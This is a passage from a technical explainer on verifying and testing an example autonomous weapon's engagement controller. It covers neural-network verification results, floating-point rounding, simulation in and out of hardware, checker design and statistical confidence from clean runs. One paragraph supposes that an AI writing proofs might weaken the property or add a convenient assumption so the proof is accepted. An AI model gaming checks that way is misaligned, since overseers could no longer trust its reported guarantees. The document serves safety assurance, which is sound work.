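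The latest results come from Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the cases in the main track (3,164 of 3,373). Some of the networks had tens of millions of parameters, compared with 13,000 for an ACAS Xu network.

### Why a stable label is not a correct one

Image classifiers are much harder to specify. Nobody can write down inequalities that describe every picture of an airliner, so researchers usually prove local robustness instead. They take one image x₀ and a small number ε, and prove that

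if every pixel of x is within ε of the same pixel of x₀, then label(x) = label(x₀).

The regions are tiny. In one benchmark for indoor robots, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. Ladner and colleagues also give results for networks that were specially trained to be easier to verify and that sort 32-by-32-pixel pictures into ten classes. For each size of change, the table shows the network with the most proved images. "Correct and proved" is the share of test images that the network labelled correctly and whose label the tool proved could not change.

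| Allowed change per pixel, on a 255-step scale | Correct | Correct and proved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8 steps | 57.2% | 35.5% |

Even a perfect score would not show that a target is hostile, because the formula compares one output of the network with another and has no term for the object in front of the camera. If the classifier labels an airliner "hostile", a tool might well prove that the label would stay the same under every small change to the pixels. A proof about x₀ also does not cover a picture of the same aircraft from another angle or through smoke, because those pictures lie far outside the region.

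ACAS Xu avoids part of this difficulty because its inputs already have physical meanings, such as distance and speed. But its proofs take those inputs as given, so they don't cover errors in measuring distance either.

Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, recommends explicit rules for high-level decisions and learned components only for tasks such as vision, where rules work badly. The five-condition controller has this design.

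### Real numbers and computer numbers

Many verification tools model calculations with exact real numbers, but processors round after each operation, so the order of addition can change the result. In ordinary 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different chips may add up a neuron's inputs in different orders and therefore produce slightly different scores.

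Rounding caused trouble at VNN-COMP in 2025, where Kaulen and colleagues found that an input could break a property on one computer and satisfy it on another. For 2026, the organisers specified which software versions they would use to replay such inputs. That made their scoring repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that it can't settle the borderline cases, because the reference computer rounds too.

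A proof that treated 0.1 as exactly one tenth would have found no drift in the Patriot's clock, because the drift came from rounding that number. One remedy is to prove the property with a margin larger than the worst possible rounding error on the weapon's own processor. Another is to use a tool that includes rounding in its calculations.

The tools can also be wrong. One test in the 2025 competition consisted of 50 properties that its designers had deliberately made false, with violations that were hard to find. α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the test, found violations of all 50. One other tool reported 12 of the false properties as proved, and another reported 18. In the long term, the organisers aim to make each tool produce a proof that other software can check.

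### What AI changes about the cost

AI is making verification much less work. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and it placed second out of 13 in the 2026 competition. Some of its rivals had been in development for years. Vibecheck settled 3,108 cases in the main track, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it.

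AI can also write proofs about ordinary code. In September 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave off-the-shelf language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs that met them, with proofs. The success rate was 82% in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Most of these programs were far smaller than a kernel, but today's models are much stronger than those in the study.

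When Vibecheck, an AI-written verifier, reports that a property holds, users have to trust its code. A proof assistant, by contrast, checks every step of a proof with a small, well-studied program, so nobody has to read the proof's 200,000 lines, and it doesn't matter whether a professor or a language model wrote them.

Making proofs easier to produce would help most with updates. A change to the code can break a proof, and teams that need months to repair it will be tempted to leave the new version unproved. If an AI can repair the proof overnight, developers could reasonably require an updated proof for every release.

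People still have to read the statement the AI has proved and the assumptions behind it. To get a proof accepted, a model might weaken the property or add a convenient assumption, such as zero delay between check and output. A controller that never fires also satisfies the invariant, so developers should ask for a second proof that it can fire when all five conditions hold. They also need to check the code around the proof. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* argues that production code is only as solid as the assumptions of its implementers, whether humans or language models. Antithesis sells testing software, so it has an interest in this argument, but Fonseca and colleagues' results support it.

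### Writing down what to prove

Proof is becoming easier faster than specification is, because a specification records what people want, and often they have not decided. Luckcuck and colleagues saw this when they worked on software for an aircraft engine. Their industrial partner supplied 14 requirements in English. The first required the controller to keep measures such as settling time "within predefined, acceptable limits" under sensor faults.

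The team rewrote the requirements in FRET, a NASA tool that translates a restricted form of English into temporal logic. At first, "sensor faults" became a true-or-false variable called *sensorfaults*. A tool can analyze that variable, but its name doesn't specify when it should be true. The team had to go back to the partner and to 20 test cases for details, such as a sensor reading that deviates from its normal value by up to a certain percentage. They then split the first requirement into several more precise ones.

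The example controller needs the same treatment. "No friendly nearby" might mean that every friendly aircraft is at least 500 metres from the target. The controller knows only measured positions, so suppose each may be off by 50 metres. Suppose also that the friendly aircraft's last report is 4 seconds old and that it flies at up to 250 metres per second. Even if the target's position is current, the measured distance must be at least

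500 + 50 + 50 + (250 × 4) = 1,600 metres

to guarantee a true distance of 500. An engineer can prove that the controller enforces this rule. The guarantee fails if errors in the field exceed 50 metres, and it never covers a friendly aircraft that has no track.

"Hostile" is harder still, because it partly describes someone's intentions, which no sensor measures. A specification might replace it with a list of tests: no valid reply to a friend-or-foe radio signal, a speed above some limit, a course towards the ship and a classifier score of at least 0.95. The proof would then show that the controller never fires on a track that fails any of these tests. An airliner with a broken transponder could pass them all. So before the engineers start the proof, commanders and their lawyers have to decide whether the list is an acceptable substitute for "hostile".

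## How software-in-the-loop simulation works

A proof covers only the situations its assumptions describe. Engineers can use software-in-the-loop (SITL) simulation to find out how the controller behaves when objects move, sensors err and data arrive late. They compile the product's actual controller code, connect it to a simulation of nearly everything around it, and run the two together.

### One time step

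Suppose the example controller protects a ship. A hostile drone approaches at 200 metres per second while a friendly helicopter flies nearby. The simulator advances in steps of a tenth of a second and has reached 12.0 seconds.

1. World (stand-in). The scenario has set the starting positions, the weather and the operator's authorisation. The simulator holds the true position of every object, and the drone is now 3,000 metres from the ship.
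2. Sensor (stand-in). A radar model takes the true distance, adds a plausible error and outputs 3,018 metres with a time stamp. A second model may replace the image classifier and output "hostile, 0.97". Developers can run the real classifier instead if the simulator draws images for it.
3. Decision (real). The weapon's tracking software adds the measurement to the drone's track. The controller tests its five conditions and outputs fire.
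4. Weapon (stand-in). A model of the interceptor works out the launch delay, the flight and the chance of a hit.
5. World update (stand-in). The drone moves 20 metres closer, and everything else moves too.
6. Check (test equipment). A separate program, the checker, compares events with a list of forbidden ones and logs any violation.

The clock then moves to 12.1 seconds and the loop starts again. A one-minute engagement takes 600 steps.

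The Department of Defense guidebook recommends running the exact software from the real system where practical. It warns that developers may need to negotiate contracts to get that software, because the supplier may own it. Testing a simplified copy instead will miss any fault that exists only in the original.

The stand-ins are often less detailed than they could be, because detail takes computing time. *aerial-autonomy-stack* (Panerati, Sajjadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone simulator from Canada's National Research Council that runs real autopilot and object-detection software. Its simulated camera produces 8 small frames a second, while the physical camera tested captures 60 much larger ones. With this reduced detail, a simulation of one drone runs about 8 to 11 times faster than real time on a laptop-class workstation, and two such simulations side by side can reach a combined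 speed-up of about 20. In a single simulation with six drones and all sensors switched on, the speed-up can fall to 1.2.

Running a simulation faster than real time works only if all the software uses the simulated clock. If the simulation ran at ten times real speed and the controller read the computer's own clock, a one-minute authorisation would last ten simulated minutes. Panerati and colleagues warn that in their system such a mismatch would make the autopilot reject its sensor data.

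Engineers also want to replay a failure exactly, which is difficult. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes how tiny differences in rounding or in the order of parallel tasks can build up until the same test passes once and fails the next time.

### Choosing the scenarios

The Department of Defense guidebook estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions to trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, bystanders, threats and friendly forces. At 20 times real speed, one computer would need about 95 years to simulate a billion one-minute engagements. Testers therefore have to choose which combinations to simulate, and they can do this in several ways.

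The oldest method is to write test cases by hand. An experienced officer might suggest a case in which a friendly helicopter takes off just as a drone arrives. Such cases are realistic and easy to explain, but they cover only problems that somebody has already imagined.

Combinatorial coverage is more systematic. Take three factors with two values each. There are eight combinations, but four runs are enough to include every pair of values:

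| Run | Weather | Data link | Friendly aircraft nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Normal | No |
| 2 | Clear | Delayed | Yes |
| 3 | Rain | Normal | Yes |
| 4 | Rain | Delayed | No |

The saving grows quickly as factors are added. Ten such factors have 1,024 combinations, but six runs can cover every pair of values. However, the four runs above would miss a fault that occurs only when rain, a delayed link and a friendly aircraft coincide.

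Quantities such as speed and angle vary continuously, so testers use space-filling designs, which spread the runs evenly over the ranges. If the drone's speed and angle of approach are each divided into five bands, a full grid takes 25 runs. A Latin hypercube, a common space-filling design, takes five and uses every band of each quantity once. For ten quantities, the grid would need almost 9.8 million runs. The guidebook recommends statistical test design of this general kind. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) were more doubtful in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon. They argued that autonomous systems respond too irregularly for such designs to guarantee adequate coverage. A failure may lie between two neighbouring runs that both pass.

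Random sampling draws scenarios according to how often their conditions are expected to occur in real engagements. If one engagement in 10,000 is expected to include a frozen data link, roughly one run in 10,000 will include one. The share of runs that fail then estimates the real failure rate, with a margin of error that depends on the number of runs.

Rare failures make this slow. Suppose the controller makes an unintended engagement in a tenth of the cases where the link freezes, or 1 in 100,000 overall. Importance sampling makes the freeze common and corrects for it afterwards. Testers could freeze the link in half of 1,000 runs and see about 50 failures. Because they have made freezes 5,000 times too common, each failure counts as 1/5,000, and the estimate is

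50 × (1/5,000) ÷ 1,000 = 1/100,000.

Random sampling would need 100,000 runs to produce one such failure on average.

Both estimates depend on the figure of 1 in 10,000. An enemy with a jammer could make freezes routine, and then the true failure rate would approach 1 in 10. Sparrow and colleagues expect the relevant distributions to be unknown for autonomous systems even without an enemy.

Falsification searches for any simulated run that fails. The tester supplies a measure of how close each run came to failure, such as the distance between a friendly helicopter and an exploding interceptor. If a take-off at 10 seconds leaves 900 metres between them and one at 14 seconds leaves 400, the search program tries later times until it finds a failure or runs out of computing time.

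Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. A violation might result from a single radar fault with a probability of 1 in 10,000, or from three late updates in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 10. If the late updates are independent, the probability of all three is 1 in 1,000. Falsification could stop after finding either failure, while adaptive stress testing aims to find the one caused by late updates, which is ten times as likely and probably more urgent to fix.

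*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) treats finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the failure rate as three separate tasks. The standard textbook on these methods is *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz, Corso and Moss), available as a preprint by 2025. Stanford University's course *Validation of Safety Critical Systems* starts with fitting and validating models and writing down the required properties before it covers searching for failures. This order is sensible because a search that uses a wrong model finds failures in the model, which may not occur in the real system.

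### Adaptive stress testing of ACAS X

The best worked example comes from aviation. ACAS X is a family of systems that warn pilots of an impending collision and tell them to climb or descend. The ACAS Xu networks are a version for pilotless aircraft. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) examined the version for airliners while the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was still developing it, looking for the ways it was most likely to fail.

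The simulator ran one real component for each aircraft, a compiled prototype of ACAS X from the FAA, and used models for the sensors, pilots and aircraft. The simulated sensors made no random errors. The simulated pilots obeyed every instruction, responding five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one. The pilots' other manoeuvres followed a statistical model, which was based on radar records of US air traffic for two-aircraft encounters.

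A failure was a near mid-air collision, with two aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search program used reinforcement learning, a method that improves its choices by trial and reward. It couldn't read the prototype's internal state, so it controlled the encounter through the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. For each simulated encounter, the total reward was

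log p₁ + log p₂ + … + B if a near-collision occurred, or
log p₁ + log p₂ + … − d if it did not.

Each p is the likelihood of the pilots' manoeuvres in one time step, B is a bonus and d is the closest distance between the aircraft. Adding the logarithms of these likelihoods is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods. With a large enough bonus, the program first looks for a near-collision and then for a more likely one.

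Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X alongside TCAS, the older system it was meant to replace, and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed.

| Search | Starting situations | Situations that led to a near-collision |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, two aircraft | 100 | 18 |
| ACAS X, three aircraft | 100 | 25 |
| ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | 2,700 | 10 |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 22 |

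In several two-aircraft cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilots responded. In one, a pilot who had been told to climb began climbing from below the other aircraft. In some three-aircraft cases, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and the same instruction, so they closed on each other without gaining any vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

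The 18% can't be read as a collision rate, because the program started from situations likely to lead to trouble and then steered them towards it. For rates, Lee and colleagues cite a separate study that randomly sampled about 75 million simulated encounters and found roughly 363 near-collisions per million for ACAS X and 436 for TCAS. The search was much better at finding examples than random sampling, which found no near-collisions in the same computing time.

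The simulated sensors had no noise, so the search could not find failures caused by noise. The simulator also left out the early traffic alerts that pilots receive, which probably made some sudden manoeuvres look more likely than they are. When a search ended without finding a near-collision, either there was none to find or the program missed it.

A weapon developer could use the side-by-side method after each software update to search for engagements in which only the new version attacks a friendly aircraft. Estimates of which engagements are most likely would be less reliable, though, because nobody has radar records of how future enemies will attack.

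### Crossing tracks and a late decision

Two faults in the example weapon show what SITL is good at and where it fails. The first is in the tracking software, which assigns each new radar measurement to the track whose last position was nearest. The radar measures positions once a second. A hostile drone flies east at 100 metres per second, and a friendly aircraft flies west at the same speed, slightly higher. Positions are in metres along the line of flight.

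| Time (seconds) | Drone | Friendly aircraft | Track labelled "hostile" | Distance between tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −60 | 60 | −60 | 120 |
| 1 | 40 | −40 | −40 | 80 |
| 2 | 140 | −140 | −140 | 280 |
| 3 | 240 | −240 | −240 | 480 |
| 4 | 340 | −340 | −340 | 680 |

At one second, the friendly aircraft is only 20 metres from the drone's last position, while the drone is 100 metres from that position, so the labels swap and stay swapped. If the Separation condition requires 500 metres, the controller holds fire until the fourth second and then fires at the friendly aircraft.

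All five conditions are true of the tracks at that moment, so a proof of the invariant would still hold. SITL exposes the fault because it runs the real tracking code against moving objects whose identities the simulator records. The fix is to compare each measurement with the track's predicted position. The drone's predicted position was −60 + 100 = 40, which is where it appeared. Engineers can then rerun thousands of crossings at different speeds and angles.

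The second fault is a missed deadline. The repaired authorisation check requires at least D seconds to remain before the authorisation expires, to allow for the delay before firing. Suppose D is 200 milliseconds. On the weapon's processor, the calculation usually takes 80 milliseconds, but it takes 350 when forty tracks arrive at once and the chip has slowed down to avoid overheating. In that case, an authorisation with 250 milliseconds left passes the check, but the weapon fires 100 milliseconds after the authorisation expires.

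SITL hides this because the simulated clock stops while the code runs, so every decision takes no simulated time. Even with the clock running, a fast office computer might finish each decision in 5 milliseconds. Millions of clean SITL runs would therefore provide no evidence about D.

### Adding the weapon's own processor

Hardware-in-the-loop simulation runs the code on the processor it will use in the field and feeds it simulated measurements in real time. Panerati and colleagues do this with the small computers their drones carry. They argue that the computer running the autonomy software is now a bigger source of surprises than the flight controller, because it has less memory, a slower graphics chip and less cooling than a developer's workstation. They can also replace the simulated network with real radios, which lose and delay messages in ways that are hard to model.

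*Event-Driven Simulation for Rapid Iterative Development of Distributed Space Flight Software* (Bell and D'Amico, 2025) lists memory use, running time, networking and task scheduling among the sources of defects that hardware tests often catch and simulation misses. It mentions NASA's Starling satellites, whose software ran out of memory in orbit.

| | SITL | HITL |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | An ordinary computer | The weapon's own |
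| Clock | Simulated, can run fast or stop | Real time |
| Swapped track labels | Exposed | Exposed, but with fewer runs |
| Missed deadline | Hidden | Exposed if the test loads and heats the processor |
| Time for 10,000 one-minute runs on one set-up | About 8 hours at 20 times real speed | About 7 days |

The condition about load matters because an HITL test with two tracks and a cool chip would also show no errors. Testers therefore create difficult conditions on purpose. In driving tests, *FaultGene* (2026) adds delays to the sensors' time stamps and flips individual bits in the processor. For the example controller, good first tests would be delays just below and just above the Freshness limit.

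HITL rigs are also scarce. Bell and D'Amico worked on a mission in which two spacecraft had to cooperate, but the main hardware rig could model only one. They used a simulator that runs the compiled flight software and models task scheduling, memory and communication delays. A SITL run could use the same method to add a 350-millisecond delay to a controller's decision, provided someone had measured that delay on the real processor.

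### What counts as a pass

A run passes if the checker logs no violation, so a pass is only as reliable as the checker. It can be difficult to decide what the right outcome would have been, which engineers call the oracle problem. According to *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a review of software testing in robotics, this is particularly hard for robots because specifications are incomplete and the physical world is uncertain. Without a reliable checker, random testing can be counted on to find only obvious faults such as crashes, according to O'Reilly's *Black Box—High-Volume Testing*. It could miss a weapon firing at the wrong aircraft, because the software can do that without crashing.

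In the crossing example, a checker that reads the tracks finds a hostile target, 680 metres of separation and no violation, while one that reads the simulator's true positions and identities detects an attack on a friendly aircraft. Amiri (2026), in *Implementation and Software-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Trans-Domain Digital Twin Architecture*, took the second approach with a simulated drone that navigates without satellites. Amiri used the drone's true position only to measure errors and never gave it to the drone's software.

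Knowing the true positions doesn't help if the rule is wrong. The faulty Freshness condition counted a track's age from the moment the update arrived. A checker written from the same specification would count it the same way and pass every shot at a target that had long since moved. *TinyMonOS* (2026) documents a similar failure in an AI-written operating system. One test kept passing although a multiplication instruction was broken, because the test used the same wrong formula to store values and to read them back. The test runner silently skipped another test because that test had no expected result.

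The list of violations can also be too short. For example, the controller could fire the ship's last ten interceptors at one drone, with every shot satisfying the five conditions. A checker that tests only those conditions would pass the run.

Testers can test the checker too. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), a paper on a benchmark for AI agents, describes planting seven kinds of defect in a checker, including one that makes it pass everything, to see whether an audit detects them. It also uses control runs with known answers, such as one in which the agent accomplishes nothing. For the example weapon, the controls could include a shot at a friendly aircraft, a shot based on a six-second-old measurement and a controller that never fires. The checker should fail all three. To catch the shot based on old data, the checker's author must work from the purpose of Freshness, preferably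 without having seen the controller's code.

Runs without a verdict need their own column in the results. In one set of tests for *TinyMonOS*, 8 of 64 runs failed and another 5 ended with no verdict. If a report listed only "8 failures in 64 runs", readers might count those 5 as passes.

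## How much confidence clean simulation runs give

If 3,000 simulated engagements all reach a verdict without a violation, the confidence this gives in the engagement controller depends partly on how testers chose the scenarios. The usual confidence calculation requires independent runs, drawn at random from the engagements testers expect in service. Runs from a falsification search don't qualify, because the search is designed to find scenarios that cause violations. If the simulator repeats itself exactly, a thousand runs of the same scenario count as one.

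### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the chance that a randomly drawn run contains a violation. As with engagements, the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a given p with 95% confidence, testers need so many runs that a controller that bad would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p).

Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, n is roughly 3/p. So after n clean runs, we can be 95% confident that p is at most about 3/n.

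If one run fails, a bad controller has two ways to do that well, with no violations or with exactly one. Testers then have to make the sum of the two chances equal 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05.

The shortcut becomes p ≤ 4.74/n.

| Violation rate to rule out | Runs needed with no violations | Runs needed with one violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
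| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | about 4,740,000 |

One violation in 3,000 runs therefore raises the upper limit on p from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630.

Testers should fix the number of runs in advance. Suppose they plan 2,995 runs, see one violation and decide to continue to a total of 4,742. A controller with a 1/1,000 chance of a violation per run has a 5% chance of completing the first batch without one. It has another 2.6% chance of one violation in the first batch and none in the extension, so the total risk of passing it is 7.6% rather than 5%.

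The 95% means that a controller with a violation rate of p or higher would fail the test at least 95% of the time. It doesn't mean that this controller has a 95% chance of having a rate below p. To claim that, someone would have to state how likely a good controller was before the runs began.

### After a code change

A violation normally leads to a fix, which means the earlier runs tested a program that nobody will field. The new version may be better, but Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a bad fix can also do unlimited damage. Unless someone can show that the old evidence still holds after the change, the count of clean runs restarts at zero.

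Restarting the count of clean runs after fixing a failure may not be cautious enough. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, recommend the older rule of keeping the failure in the record and assuming that the fix changed nothing. In one of their examples, a program needs 4,602 clean demands to support a 99% chance of handling the next 46. If it fails once, the rule requires 9,229 demands in total, whereas a developer who restarted the count would need another 4,602 after the fix.

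In SITL at 20 times real speed, one computer can run 30,000 one-minute engagements in 25 hours, so developers could repeat the whole campaign after every change. Each repeat needs newly drawn scenarios, because the programmers have already seen the old scenario that failed and have made the software pass it.

The same 30,000 runs take three weeks on one HITL rig, and live trials cost far more, so developers have a strong reason to argue that old results from these tests still count after a code change. To support this, they might prove that the changed code cannot affect the fire output and check that the rest of the binary is identical. Saying only that the change was small is a much weaker argument, since a two-word change was enough to repair line 11 of the example controller.

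### Failure rates too low to test

A common target for aircraft systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to demonstrate similar reliability in software. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is about ten billion hours, so testers could expect to wait 1,141,550 years for a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

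Fixing bugs along the way doesn't make the plan workable. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from one experimental program and found that 23 bugs would have to be removed before it met the target, and that the last of them would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route. Take an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and then watches it run without failure for a time t₀. For that observer, the chance that it will survive a further time t is

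t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

After a clean run of any length, the chance of another equally long clean run is one half. A thousand clean hours therefore give even odds of another thousand, and even odds of a billion require a billion clean hours first. Littlewood and Strigini also analysed test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, total test time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Testing finds the frequent faults early, so each later improvement takes more testing.

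Part of this argument may not apply to an engagement controller. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones because they also have to protect against the enemy. If the requirement is at most one unintended engagement in 10,000, a day of simulation is enough by the formula. Engagements are also short and rare, and Butler and Finelli concede that testers can measure very low failure rates in a system that seldom has to act, if each test runs quickly. Three billion one-minute engagements, enough to rule out a failure rate of one in a billion, would take a thousand computers about 104 days at 20 times real speed.

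Computing power therefore removes much of the practical obstacle that Butler and Finelli described, at least for simulated engagements. But the checker might still miss violations, and the runs might not resemble use in the field. If each of those three billion runs began on a freshly started computer, none would reveal a clock error like the Patriot's, which took about 20 hours to become dangerous.

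### Adding a proof to the clean runs

The zero-failure bound does not account for what engineers knew before the first run. A team that has reviewed the code and proved its invariant has some reason to expect clean runs, and Bayesian inference lets the team include it by starting with a probability and revising it as results arrive. The usual objection is that people rarely know enough to state a complete starting distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors supply only one or two statements they can defend, and the rest of the distribution is filled in as pessimistically as those statements allow.

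Suppose assessors trust the proof and its assumptions enough to be 90% confident that the example controller never commits a violation in the simulated conditions. They claim to know nothing about the other 10%. The goal is 95% confidence that p is at most 1 in 10,000.

The pessimistic assumption is that a faulty controller has a violation rate only just above the limit. A much worse one would soon give itself away. At the start, the odds in favour of the controller are 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. A perfect controller always passes n runs, while the faulty one passes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The odds after n clean runs are therefore 9 ÷ (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting them equal to 19 gives

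n = ln(9/19) ÷ ln(0.9999) ≈ 7,500.

That is a quarter of the 30,000 runs that the zero-failure bound requires. The saving comes entirely from the starting confidence, as other values show:

| Confidence in a perfect controller before the runs | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 7,500 |
| 70% | about 21,000 |
| 50% | about 29,400 |
| 10% | about 51,400 |

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to self-driving cars. RAND, a US think tank, had calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was as safe as human drivers. Zhao and colleagues found that the fleet would need 69 million miles if assessors started out 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if they started out 10% confident.

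A single violation would invalidate the 90% case for the controller by proving that the controller isn't perfect. The assessors have made no claim about imperfect controllers, so the cautious answer would then be zero confidence, however many clean runs followed. To regain confidence, they would need separate evidence that a controller with a remaining fault would still be good enough.

The weak point is the source of the 90%. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded in all n of its past uses, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% therefore takes eight successes out of eight, on similar products that have been in service long enough to confirm that they succeeded. Few developers of autonomous weapons could produce such a record. The bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found around three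 verified systems would also count against a high figure. Conservative Bayesian inference is still better than an informal judgment that the proof and the tests together look convincing, because somebody has to write down the 90%, and others can then challenge it.

Assessors can also use the method to estimate how many more clean miles a code change requires. In the car example, suppose the old version has completed its 69 million clean miles. If assessors are certain that the new version is no less safe, it needs no further miles. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed. The new version can need more miles than the old one because it lacks the old version's strong safety case and relies only on the claim that it is probably no worse.

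Doubts about the test itself put a ceiling on confidence. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for the possibility that runs pass together for a bad reason, such as scenarios that are too easy or a checker that misses failures. One of their examples starts with 70% confidence in a fault-free system. If assessors also give a 10% chance to this kind of linked result, then even an unlimited number of clean runs brings them to only

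0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.1) = 87.5%.

After enough clean runs, the only remaining explanations are that the controller is perfect or that the test cannot expose a bad one, and more runs of the same test won't show which is true. If the assessors can claim only a very low failure rate, not perfection, their confidence eventually falls as clean runs accumulate.

### More runs do not close the gap to the field

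Some real engagements will take place in conditions that the simulator does not reproduce, for instance because nobody modelled a certain kind of jamming. Let q be the share of such engagements, and assume that in all the others the controller behaves exactly as it did in simulation. Nothing in the simulation results limits the failure rate in the share q, which could be anything up to 100%. The field failure rate is therefore at most

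p(1 − q) + q.

Littlewood and Strigini give the reasoning behind this formula when they suggest that a cautious assessor assume failure whenever an assumption does not hold.

Take a million clean runs and q = 1%. The zero-failure bound gives p ≤ 0.000003, so the field failure rate is at most

0.000003 × 0.99 + 0.01 ≈ 0.010003,

or about 1 in 100. A billion clean runs would lower this to 0.010000003. The developers could pay for a thousand times as much computing and improve their bound by three parts in ten thousand.

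The result limits what the developers can claim from their runs, but it does not predict how often the controller will fail. The controller may work perfectly well under jamming that nobody simulated, and its true failure rate could then be close to zero, but the runs would not show that.

A few live trials in the right place can do what the extra computing cannot. Suppose that the developers manage to stage the missing conditions on a range and complete 30 clean trials. The shortcut 3/n limits the failure rate there to 10%, and the overall bound becomes

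0.000003 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001,

or 1 in 1,000. The confidence is slightly lower, because the calculation relies on two 95% limits at once and both hold together with at least 90% confidence. Even so, thirty trials have improved the bound tenfold. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998), a review of Pentagon testing, made the same point without the formula, noting that a few extra operational runs may often tell evaluators more than many model runs.

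The Council's figures for the launch unit of the Javelin anti-tank missile show how far reliability can fall from one test setting to another, even with real hardware. The unit averaged 482 hours between mission failures in one laboratory test, but only 32 in the first operational test, with typical soldiers. Rough handling by soldiers can't explain the whole drop, because two tests in between, also without soldiers, had already given 189 and 89 hours. These were physical tests of a whole unit, so the figures don't measure any simulator's error.

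Developers can't measure q directly. They can list the conditions they know they have left out and estimate how often each will occur, but they can't list conditions nobody has thought of. An enemy can also increase q, which raises the bound by almost the same amount.

### Checks that fail together

Developers often respond to such limits by pointing to several layers of checking. Suppose that code review, proof and simulation each miss 10% of dangerous faults. If their misses are independent, only one dangerous fault in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) gets past all three.

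The classic experiment on this kind of multiplication used a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the program separately from the same specification, and published the results in 1986. The program had to evaluate 15 conditions on a set of radar points and combine them into a decision. Each version first had to pass 200 tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

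The versions were reliable, with an average failure rate of 0.0007 per input. But different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and the experimenters rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Later analysis traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of fault, largely in the geometry that the specification required.

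*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. Agents using 23 language models wrote 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the 200-test screen. Two or more programs failed on the same input for 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, so changing the model or the language did not remove them.

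Diversity was still useful. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and let each group decide by majority vote. Average failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and about two-thirds of the groups had no failures. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have averaged less than one failure per million. A developer who multiplied the separate failure rates would therefore have underestimated the groups' average failure rate by a factor of more than a hundred.

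Littlewood and Strigini explain why even genuine separation doesn't make versions fail independently. Some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is probably a hard one, and the next version is more likely than usual to fail on it too. Testing can't easily rule out this dependence. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure, and an analyst who then assumed independence would expect one only about every ten billion hours.

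Code review, proof and simulation differ from one another more than the 27 student programs did, so their misses may well overlap less. But they usually share a specification. Suppose each method misses 10% of dangerous faults, and half of those misses are specification errors, which none of the three can detect. Then at least 5% of dangerous faults get past all three, 50 times the 0.1% that multiplying the miss rates gives. The faulty Freshness condition was a specification error. A separately written specification would probably add more protection than a fourth check against the first one.

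### Combining simulated runs with a few live ones

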